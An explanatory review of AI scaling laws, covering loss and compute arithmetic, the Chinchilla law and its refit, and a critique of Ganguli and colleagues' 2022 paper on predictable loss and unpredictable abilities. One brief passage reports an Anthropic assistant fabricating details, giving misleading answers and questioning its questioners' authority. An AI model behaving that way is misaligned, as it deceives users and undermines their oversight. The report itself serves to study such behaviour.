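# How Reliably Scaling Improves AI Capabilities, and What Remains Unpredictable

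## What is being scaled, and what would count as a reliable gain?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means improving a model by giving it more adjustable numbers, more data to learn from, and more computation both during training and while it works on an answer. Much of the progress in large generative models, which produce text, computer code or images, has come from scaling. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a bet that computing power will continue to matter.

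As language models grow, their average error in predicting text falls so smoothly that researchers describe it with a formula, called a scaling law. The models' abilities change less regularly as that error falls. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, has this mismatch as its central thesis. Judging whether the thesis is right requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

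### Prediction and loss

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text, and repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens.

Loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. Suppose a text runs "She put the kettle on the" and continues with "stove". The more probability the model had put on "stove", the smaller its loss:

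| Probability assigned to "stove" | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |

The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens. If three tokens in a row had the probabilities in the table, the average loss would be 2.23. Raising the number *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 9.3, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among nine equally likely tokens. The average loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

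*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss, because text is partly random. For example, a sentence could put a kettle on the table or somewhere else. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the irreducible loss is hard to estimate in advance.

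### Parameters, tokens and training compute

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its parameters, and their count, N, is what people usually mean by the size of a model. D stands for the number of tokens that the model processes in training. Training compute, C, is the total arithmetic of the training run, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or one multiplication. A rule of thumb connects the three:

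C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) calculates the training compute for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made scaling famous. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

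The rule leaves out some of the work, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Brown and colleagues put the omission at typically under 10% for the models they compared. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) is 12% to 20% above the rule's estimate for three of Meta's Llama 2 models, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier. Errors of that size hardly matter when the models being compared differ in compute by a factor of a hundred.

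A larger error is possible with newer designs. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network handles each token. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 376 billion parameters, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers, but uses only 23.6 billion of them per token. Its first and longest training stage used 15.1 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters in the formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that stage, some seven times the figure for GPT-3. Using all the parameters would give an answer sixteen times too high. The comparison with GPT-3 also shows that "bigger" is ambiguous by itself, since K2-Horizon's flagship has more than twice GPT-3's total parameters but uses about a seventh as many per token, and it trained on fifty times as much data.

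### Where the compute goes

*K2-Horizon* is also useful because the team documented every stage of the work. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge it will ever have. Pretraining takes most of the compute, and developers can add more by enlarging the model, training it on more tokens, or both. The K2 Team then continued the same kind of training on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, which many developers now call mid-training.

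Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate demonstrations of good work. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a verifier (a program, model or person that judges answers) scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes successful behaviour more likely. For its flagship model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, and merged the results into one model. Compute for reinforcement learning can go into more tasks, more attempts at each task, or more rounds of adjustment. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about 10 FLOP per parameter for each token of an attempt, compared with 6 in pretraining. Generating the attempt takes 2, a pass through a reference copy of the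 model takes 2, and an ordinary training update takes 6.

Finally, developers can scale inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer a question. Writing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or roughly 47 billion FLOP for the K2-Horizon flagship. A developer can multiply this compute by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, by sampling many answers and choosing among them, or by searching through partial solutions. Unlike training, which happens once, inference uses compute for every question.

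Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and inference compute, though extra pretraining compute still helps. There is no settled way to divide a budget among these stages. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and Lee (2026) call the question poorly understood, and even in their simplified mathematical model, the best share for reinforcement learning does not consistently rise or fall as the budget grows. A claim that "more compute" helped is therefore incomplete unless it names the stage, because a pattern that holds for pretraining may not hold for reinforcement learning.

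### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For loss L and model size N, the simplest version is

L = (N₀ / N)^α

where N₀ and α are constants that researchers obtain by fitting the formula to data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = α log N₀ − α log N

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore usually plot loss against size on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), and the points fall on a line.

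The line represents steady progress in one sense, but each step along it takes a multiple of the resources needed for the one before. Kaplan and colleagues found α to be about 0.076 for model size, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% cut. Cutting the loss by 10% takes four times the parameters, a second 10% cut takes sixteen times the original number, and a third takes sixty-four times. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large, assuming that data and compute never became the bottleneck and that the line stayed straight.

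The line cannot stay straight forever, because the formula would eventually predict a loss below the irreducible floor. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their own data but accepted that one must come. A common fix is to add a constant, E, for the floor, so that only the part of the loss above E follows the power law. A deeper problem is that, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy falls as a power law at all. The law describes past training runs very well, but long extrapolations call for caution because no agreed theory guarantees that it will keep holding.

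### Scores on particular tasks

Users care about what a model can do, which loss indicates only indirectly at best. Researchers therefore also test models on downstream tasks such as arithmetic, translation or programming, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems and a way of marking the answers. The most common score is accuracy, the percentage of problems the model gets right. On questions with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 27% may not reflect any ability. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising in a straight line however well the model scales.

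Programming benchmarks often use a score called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test OpenAI's Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems with automatic tests. On one problem, a single program from Codex passed the tests with probability 0.005. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. On another problem, with a success rate of 0.17 per attempt, ten attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success.

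In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated what share of all possible sets of k programs would contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

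Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The model was the same in both cases, so two pass@k scores are comparable only if k is the same. The higher figure also assumes there is a way to identify a correct program among the hundred, and without one, much of the gain from repeated attempts disappears. Codex-S, a further-trained version, solved 37.7% of the problems on the first attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests themselves to select from 100 programs. It solved 44.5% when they instead selected the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token.

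### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Scaling works" can mean that more scale improves performance, that developers can predict how much it will improve, or that they can predict which new abilities will appear. A company might be right to expect a better model next year without knowing how much better it will be. It might forecast the loss to within a percent without knowing whether the model will be able to do organic chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues hold that loss is predictable but specific abilities are not, so an accurate loss forecast supports their first claim and has little bearing on the second.

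The least demanding claim about scaling is that it improves performance. The best evidence for this comes from families of models that differ only in size, which are uncommon. A new commercial model normally differs from its predecessor in data, design and post-training as well as scale, and any of these could explain an improvement. The K2 Team came close to a controlled comparison by training four models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. But the models still differed in design, and a mixture-of-experts model nearly matched a conventional one with seven times as many active parameters. A plateau would be evidence against the claim, as would tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling and the subject of *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One such task is enough to refute the claim that scale always helps, but it would take a great many to show that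 scale doesn't help on average.

Showing that developers can calculate an improvement in advance requires a forecast made before the large model exists, from small models only, with a stated margin of error. Fitting a curve to finished models is not enough, because some curve will always fit if the choice of formula is free enough. Misses outside the stated margin count against the claim, as does disagreement among competent forecasters. Forecasters can easily disagree, since their results depend on many choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law research, warns that the equation, the training setup and the optimization method can each affect the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it. Forecasts of loss and of benchmark scores should also be judged separately, because success with one does not carry over to the other. Benchmark scores are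 harder to forecast, but developers do act on such forecasts. The K2 Team chose its mixture of training data by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, which shows confidence in the method but is weaker evidence than a published comparison of predicted and actual scores.

Predicting new abilities is harder still. A convincing success would be a correct forecast that named an ability no existing model had and the rough scale at which it would appear, from a record that also included failed forecasts. Abilities that developers discover only after training, or that users discover after release, would be evidence against reliable prediction. The loss curve helps little because loss is averaged over all the text and, as Ganguli and colleagues observe, any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that a larger model learns to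 add perfectly, so its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. The average loss would fall by only 0.00005, which is too little for anyone to notice on the curve.

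## What did Ganguli and colleagues claim in 2022, and what was their evidence?

Ganguli and colleagues wrote their February 2022 paper for policymakers and funders as well as engineers. They acknowledged that earlier research had made the individual points, which they joined into one argument. They argued that the predictable fall in loss attracts investment, while the unpredictability of a model's abilities, inputs and outputs makes it hard to know what the model will do once people use it.

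Ganguli and colleagues claimed that large generative models have four features. Their general performance improves smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. They accept inputs from any domain, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. Their outputs are open-ended, so even a familiar question can get an unexpected answer. The abstract on Anthropic's website calls this combination "unusual", which is more accurate than "paradoxical", the word in the conference version, because the features don't contradict each other.

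### Smooth gains in general

When Ganguli and colleagues say that general capability improves predictably with scale, they mean that loss on a broad body of text falls predictably and that models with lower loss tend to do better on downstream tasks, on average. They rely on the curves of Kaplan and colleagues for the fall in loss, and they describe the link between loss and downstream performance as loose.

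Some of the best evidence for that link came from Gopher, a family of six language models that the AI company DeepMind built, with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. All six trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of size. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared the largest model with the best of the smaller ones on 152 tasks. The largest did better on 136 of them, with a relative gain of over 25% on 79. The exceptions included abstract algebra and high school mathematics, where a smaller model did better.

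Anthropic's own example of smooth improvement was a film recommender. The researchers used MovieLens, a public collection of a million film ratings from about 6,000 people, and asked language models to predict 10,000 withheld ratings. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender and occupation, listed up to 500 films with that person's ratings, and then named another film. To get the model's prediction, the researchers averaged the possible ratings of 1 to 5 stars, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

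The typical error (root mean square error) fell smoothly with model size, from 1.06 stars for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Random guessing gives an error of 1.91, and predicting each film's average rating gives 0.98, so the largest model only just beat a method that ignores personal taste. The best specialised systems reached 0.82. Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and calculated that a language model used in this way would need 800 trillion parameters to match them, about 15,000 times as many as the 52 billion in Anthropic's largest model. The exact figure deserves little trust because the extrapolation is so long, but it clearly implied that this was an impractical way to build a film recommender.

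### Three abrupt gains

For abrupt gains, Ganguli and colleagues took three examples from earlier papers, one of which, on GPT-3, several of them had helped to write.

| Models | Task | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Three-digit addition | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Gopher | MMLU | Under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
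| Google's program-writing models | Short Python programs | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from human exams in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 showed a smaller jump on it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the three smaller GPT-3 models scored near chance and the largest scored 43.9%.

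Ganguli and colleagues use the weather to explain how sudden jumps in ability can coexist with a smooth loss curve. Daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average because single days vary far more than averages do. A simple hypothetical case shows the same pattern. Suppose models went from complete failure to complete success on each of 1,000 tasks at a different size, and those sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 million to 100 billion parameters. Average accuracy would climb in an almost straight line on that scale, even though accuracy on each task jumped all at once.

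However, 1,000 tasks that each improved gradually could produce the same line. The comparison with weather shows that a smooth average is compatible with sudden jumps, but it doesn't show that jumps happen. Evidence of jumps has to come from individual tasks, and each of the three examples has a weakness.

The Gopher evidence is limited by a large gap between model sizes. The six models have 44 million, 117 million, 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so the last step is a factor of 39. Rae and colleagues report overall MMLU scores of 25.7%, 27.3%, 29.5% and 60.0% for the four largest. If accuracy rose evenly across the last step, each doubling in size added nearly six percentage points, compared with about one among the smaller models. Improvement clearly sped up, but no one can tell from these scores whether accuracy jumped at a particular size or rose steeply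 and steadily.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. In the last step up in model size, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 81.8% in high school psychology, but only from 23.0% to 23.7% in high school mathematics, still no better than guessing. The size at which scores rise above chance also depends on how a model is trained, as well as on the benchmark. UnifiedQA, a model with only 11 billion parameters that its developers had fine-tuned to answer questions, scored 48.9%, higher than the largest GPT-3.

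Forecasts of MMLU progress were not badly wrong, either. Rae and colleagues cite 73 competitive forecasters who, in September 2021, predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, between six and eighteen months earlier than forecast. Predicting the field's best score differs from predicting Gopher's score from smaller Gopher models, but the forecast suggests that the result was less surprising than the chart makes it look.

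GPT-3's addition scores have a similar gap, since the largest model is over thirteen times the size of the next one. The 13-billion-parameter model got only 8% of three-digit sums right, but it got about half of two-digit sums right. That gave some reason to expect progress on longer sums, though probably not the 80% that the largest model scored on three-digit ones. The largest model got every two-digit sum right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit sums. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its success, because OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

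### One set of programs, two curves

With Google's models, the jump falls between two sizes only a factor of two apart, so a gap in the data can't explain it, but the choice of measure may. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had each model write 80 programs for each of 500 beginner-level problems, and measured success in two ways. The share of problems that at least one program solved rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60%. The share of all programs that were correct also rose, but less predictably. Ganguli and colleagues' figures of 6% and 13% are shares of programs. If they had quoted the share of problems solved, the same experiment would have been an example of smooth scaling.

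The choice of measure is probably not the whole story, though. For 100 of the problems, in their original wording, Austin and colleagues give exact results at three sizes:

| Parameters | Problems with at least one correct program | Programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 4.5% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 8.0% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 20.8% |

The roughly three doublings from 8 to 68 billion parameters added a total of 13 points to the share of problems solved, and the next doubling added 15. Improvement on both measures therefore sped up at the end, at least on these problems. However, a sample of 100 is small, and the scores depended heavily on which worked examples the researchers put in the prompt. After Austin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 374 further problems, the gaps between sizes became more even, which suggests that some of the unevenness came from prompting.

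The scoring gave no partial credit, so a sum with one wrong digit counted as a complete failure, as did a program that passed two of its three tests. A model could therefore improve considerably without its score rising, and researchers have since disputed whether the jumps would still appear under more lenient scoring.

Three examples chosen because they show jumps can't establish how common jumps are. Ganguli and colleagues offer only their own impression, which they label anecdotal, that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but "are not especially rare". GPT-3's results include many smooth curves. For example, accuracy rose gradually with size on most of the word-unscrambling puzzles that OpenAI gave the same models. The 152 Gopher tasks can't show how common jumps are either, because the size gap between the largest model and the next largest is too wide to distinguish sudden gains from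 rapid ones. The three examples do show that researchers who drew a straight line through only the smaller models' scores would have badly underestimated the largest model. That is a serious problem for forecasting even if all the curves turn out to be continuous.

### Abilities that nobody had looked for

An ability can also surprise a developer who never thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, which gave them general access to GPT-3 through the game.

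For their main experiment on this point, Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, a use they thought nobody should adopt. COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm, scores this risk for the US justice system. The news organisation ProPublica had published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended. It found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Other researchers later found similar errors and biases when people with little or no experience of criminal justice made the predictions from a short description.

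Anthropic gave its language models the same short description of each defendant, with their sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Each prompt began with 50 solved examples drawn at random from the data, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". They ran the experiment twice, once with the defendant's race in the description and once without it.

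Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the 52-billion-parameter model, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Including race made no significant difference to accuracy, but it affected which defendants the model got wrong. A false positive is a person who was predicted to reoffend and didn't. The table shows the ratio of the false positive rate among Black defendants to the rate among white defendants, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

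| System | Ratio of false-positive rates, Black to white |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1.92 |
| Largest language model, race left out | 1.5 |
| Largest language model, race included | 2.21 |

In absolute terms, the language model made fewer of these errors than COMPAS. With race included, its false-positive rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (Those rates imply a ratio of about 2.4 for the language model, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.) Ganguli and colleagues caution that there are many definitions of fairness, that no algorithm can satisfy all of them at once, and that crime data of this kind contain measurement errors and biases. They also found no clear trend with model size on another measure, the ratio of accuracy between the two groups.

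Ganguli and colleagues write of "such abrupt emergence" when introducing the experiment, but the results show no sudden jump. Accuracy climbed towards the COMPAS level as models grew, and the false-positive ratio rose smoothly from around 12 billion parameters. A developer with a few of these measurements could probably have predicted the next one, but no developer would have had them, because the models were never meant to predict crime. This source of surprise is separate from the jumps in arithmetic, and it would remain even if every ability improved smoothly. However, the 50 solved examples in the prompt supplied part of the skill, so the experiment does not quite show that the model already had it.

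### Outputs that nobody can list in advance

Ganguli and colleagues discussed unpredictable outputs more briefly, because other researchers had already studied them. In one conversation, they asked an Anthropic assistant to tell them something offensive. It listed offences by other AI systems and invented some of the details. When they asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and questioned their authority.

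They also measured toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. They took 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic, and had models of several sizes write 25 continuations of each. They scored every continuation from 0 to 1 with an automatic detector, then used a regression to separate the effect of model size from that of the snippet. Toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with size. So a harmful tendency can grow along with useful abilities while the loss improves as predicted. The researchers say they do not know how noticeable the increase would be to a human reader, and they warn that such detectors can be biased against minority groups.

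They also cite Gopher as showing a very similar trend, which is only partly right. Rae and colleagues found that larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, but the effect levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. When the models wrote without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with size. Larger models may be better at matching the style of their prompts. Anthropic's regression can't test that explanation, because it estimates a single effect of size for toxic and harmless snippets together. The larger Gopher models were also better at recognising toxic text, which is useful for moderation.

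### Why build something you can't fully predict?

Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to push ahead with large models despite being unable to foresee what the models would do, mainly for economic reasons. A scaling law lets a company estimate how much it must spend to reach a given loss. If something valuable improves predictably as the loss falls, the company can estimate the return as well. A large training run then looks more like an engineering project than a research gamble, which makes it easier to justify to the people who control the budget.

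The condition about value is important because predicting a model's loss doesn't by itself make the model valuable. Ganguli and colleagues argue that many products depend on average performance across many uses. A search company doesn't need to know which queries a better model will improve, as long as it improves enough of them. This is plausible for a search engine, but less so for a product that depends on one particular ability. For such a product, a smooth trend can also be a reason not to spend money on a larger model, as the film recommender shows.

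Developers can also use scaling laws for more routine work, such as checking whether a design change still matters at large scale or helps no more than making the model 10% bigger. And if a larger model does no better than a smaller one, engineers know to look for a bug, perhaps in the data or hardware.

Scientific interest and prestige added to the economic motive. The obstacles were the cost of training, a shortage of skilled engineers, unsolved safety problems and a lack of agreed standards for release. Ganguli and colleagues judged that the motives outweighed the obstacles. Within two years of GPT-3, organisations in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom had announced nine more language models with over 100 billion parameters. The computation used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold in a decade, and the share of these experiments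 done at universities had fallen sharply. The researchers acknowledge that the data on computation were incomplete, but a graduate student had trained one of the larger models of about 2012 on a single desktop computer, while GPT-3 cost several million dollars.

Predictable loss helps safety work much less. Tests on a small model can't reveal a dangerous ability that only larger models have, and tests on the large model find only what the testers think to look for. A company can therefore have good commercial reasons to release a model while knowing little about the harm it could do. This part of the argument holds even if jumps are rare, as long as at least one of them involves a dangerous ability.

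### What they recommended, and what they left open

Ganguli and colleagues condensed the argument into a short policy memo in September 2022, whose five recommendations the paper explains in more detail. They wanted governments to subsidise computing power for academic researchers, so that people without a commercial stake could study large models. The cost seemed manageable, since training a leading model then cost roughly one to ten million dollars, compared with five billion for the Large Hadron Collider.

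Ganguli and colleagues urged developers to invest in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour before release, and to publish their methods. They also asked for better evaluation tools, especially ones that search for unknown abilities instead of measuring known ones against a fixed benchmark. The crime-prediction experiment supports this request, since no fixed benchmark would have included that task. They suggested that companies experiment with outside oversight, such as board members elected to represent civil society. They also suggested that governments monitor deployed systems, support independent auditing and eventually turn good practice into law.

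Ganguli and colleagues also recommended studying abrupt jumps, which they acknowledged were poorly understood. They asked how often jumps occur, whether certain kinds of task are prone to them, why they happen, and whether any leading indicator predicts them. They proposed surveying jumps systematically across research tasks and possibly commercial ones. To find the causes, they suggested mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

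## How reliably does prediction error fall as models, data and compute grow?

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind remeasured how loss falls with scale, using larger models than Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020. Loss still fell smoothly, as the 2020 formula predicted. But the team concluded that the formula gave the wrong split between model size and training data, so developers had been using more compute than they needed to reach a given loss.

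### The early curves

Scaling laws are older than large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu studied machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They found that error on new examples fell as a power law, with exponents that no theory explained.

Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on language and covered a much wider range of scale than was usual. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets held between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They fitted a separate power law for each resource, on the assumption that the other resources were plentiful:

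| Resource | Exponent | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The design of the network mattered little. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48 layers and a similar number of parameters. The models' loss was higher on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, but by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as loss on the original data fell.

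They also calculated that developers with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. They trained GPT-3 and Gopher on 300 billion tokens each, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, on 270 billion.

### The Chinchilla law

To check that advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The team used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

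"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute. In the first, the researchers trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest used up the budget before they had seen enough text. In the third, they fitted one formula to all the final losses.

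The three methods agreed fairly well, with the best number of parameters growing as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work. With a hundred times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means a model 29 times as large trained on 3.5 times the data, while an exponent of 0.50 means ten times as much of each.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is now the standard scaling law for pretraining:

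L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A / N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because a finite network can only approximate a perfect predictor. B / D^β is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. The last two terms make up the reducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Finding the best split takes a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, a budget of C allows D = C / (6N) tokens, and the loss becomes

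L = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the bottom of the valley, where

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

This means that, at the best split, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would cut the loss by the same amount. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best model size and number of tokens for any budget:

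N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute. Putting these values back into the law shows how fast loss falls when a developer always chooses the best split:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind could test the law's advice against Gopher, its model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained one at the top of that range, called Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give these losses:

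| Model | Irreducible loss | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

(Rounding accounts for a difference of 0.001 in the second row.) Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from a shortage of data. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

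Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, as forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on 19 parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, and Chinchilla predicted all of them more accurately, though the researchers warn that its larger training set may have contained some of the test material. Chinchilla also beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The largest of the nine fixed compute budgets in their experiments was about a 190th of Gopher's, so these results tested the forecast well beyond the data.

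This test was limited, however. Chinchilla also used a better optimization method and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models at this scale and none of intermediate size. The comparison therefore shows that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but not whether 70 billion parameters was the best choice.

### What changed when others refitted the law

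The formula's constants are less certain than its general shape. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, suspected a mistake because the published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had used 20. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They then refitted the formula without five outliers.

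Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the estimated loss from limited data by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The Hoffmann team's fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the team's lead researchers later confirmed. This fault produced implausibly narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

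The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Putting both sets through the formulas above gives:

| Quantity | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher's loss | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's loss | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss of an infinitely large model on 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.949 |
| Best model size for Chinchilla's compute | 32 billion | 73 billion |
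| Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

The refit puts the best model for that budget at 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built, and brings the formula into line with the other two methods. (Hoffmann and colleagues got 40 billion parameters from the formula, not 32 billion, because they used the unrounded exponents.) But the refit more than halves the predicted improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, from 0.057 to 0.026. Unlike the original fit, it also predicts that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would beat Chinchilla.

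The last row of the table follows from the exponent αβ/(α+β), which is 0.154 with the published constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91 times the compute, with the published constants and about 49 times with the refitted ones. The refitted exponents are uncertain, and moving both up or down by one standard error, about 0.02, gives a range of roughly 40 to 60 times.

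On the refitted constants, halving the reducible loss takes less compute, but there is also less of it to halve, because the refit raises the estimate of irreducible loss. Starting from a model about as good as Chinchilla, 90 times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.12 on the published constants and only 0.09 on the refitted ones. How much compute it takes to halve the reducible loss depends heavily on an estimate of how random text is.

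### Are the returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws of this kind, which encouraged companies to spend so heavily on scale, actually show steeply diminishing returns. The arithmetic supports this. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. With the published Chinchilla constants, halving the total loss is impossible because the result would be below the irreducible level. Halving the reducible part takes 91 times the compute. Each further halving multiplies the compute by 91 again, to about 8,300 and then 760,000 times the original amount, and removes half as much loss as the one before. For a model like Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the total loss only from about 1.93 to 1.81, and would take nearly 8 times the parameters and 12 times the tokens.

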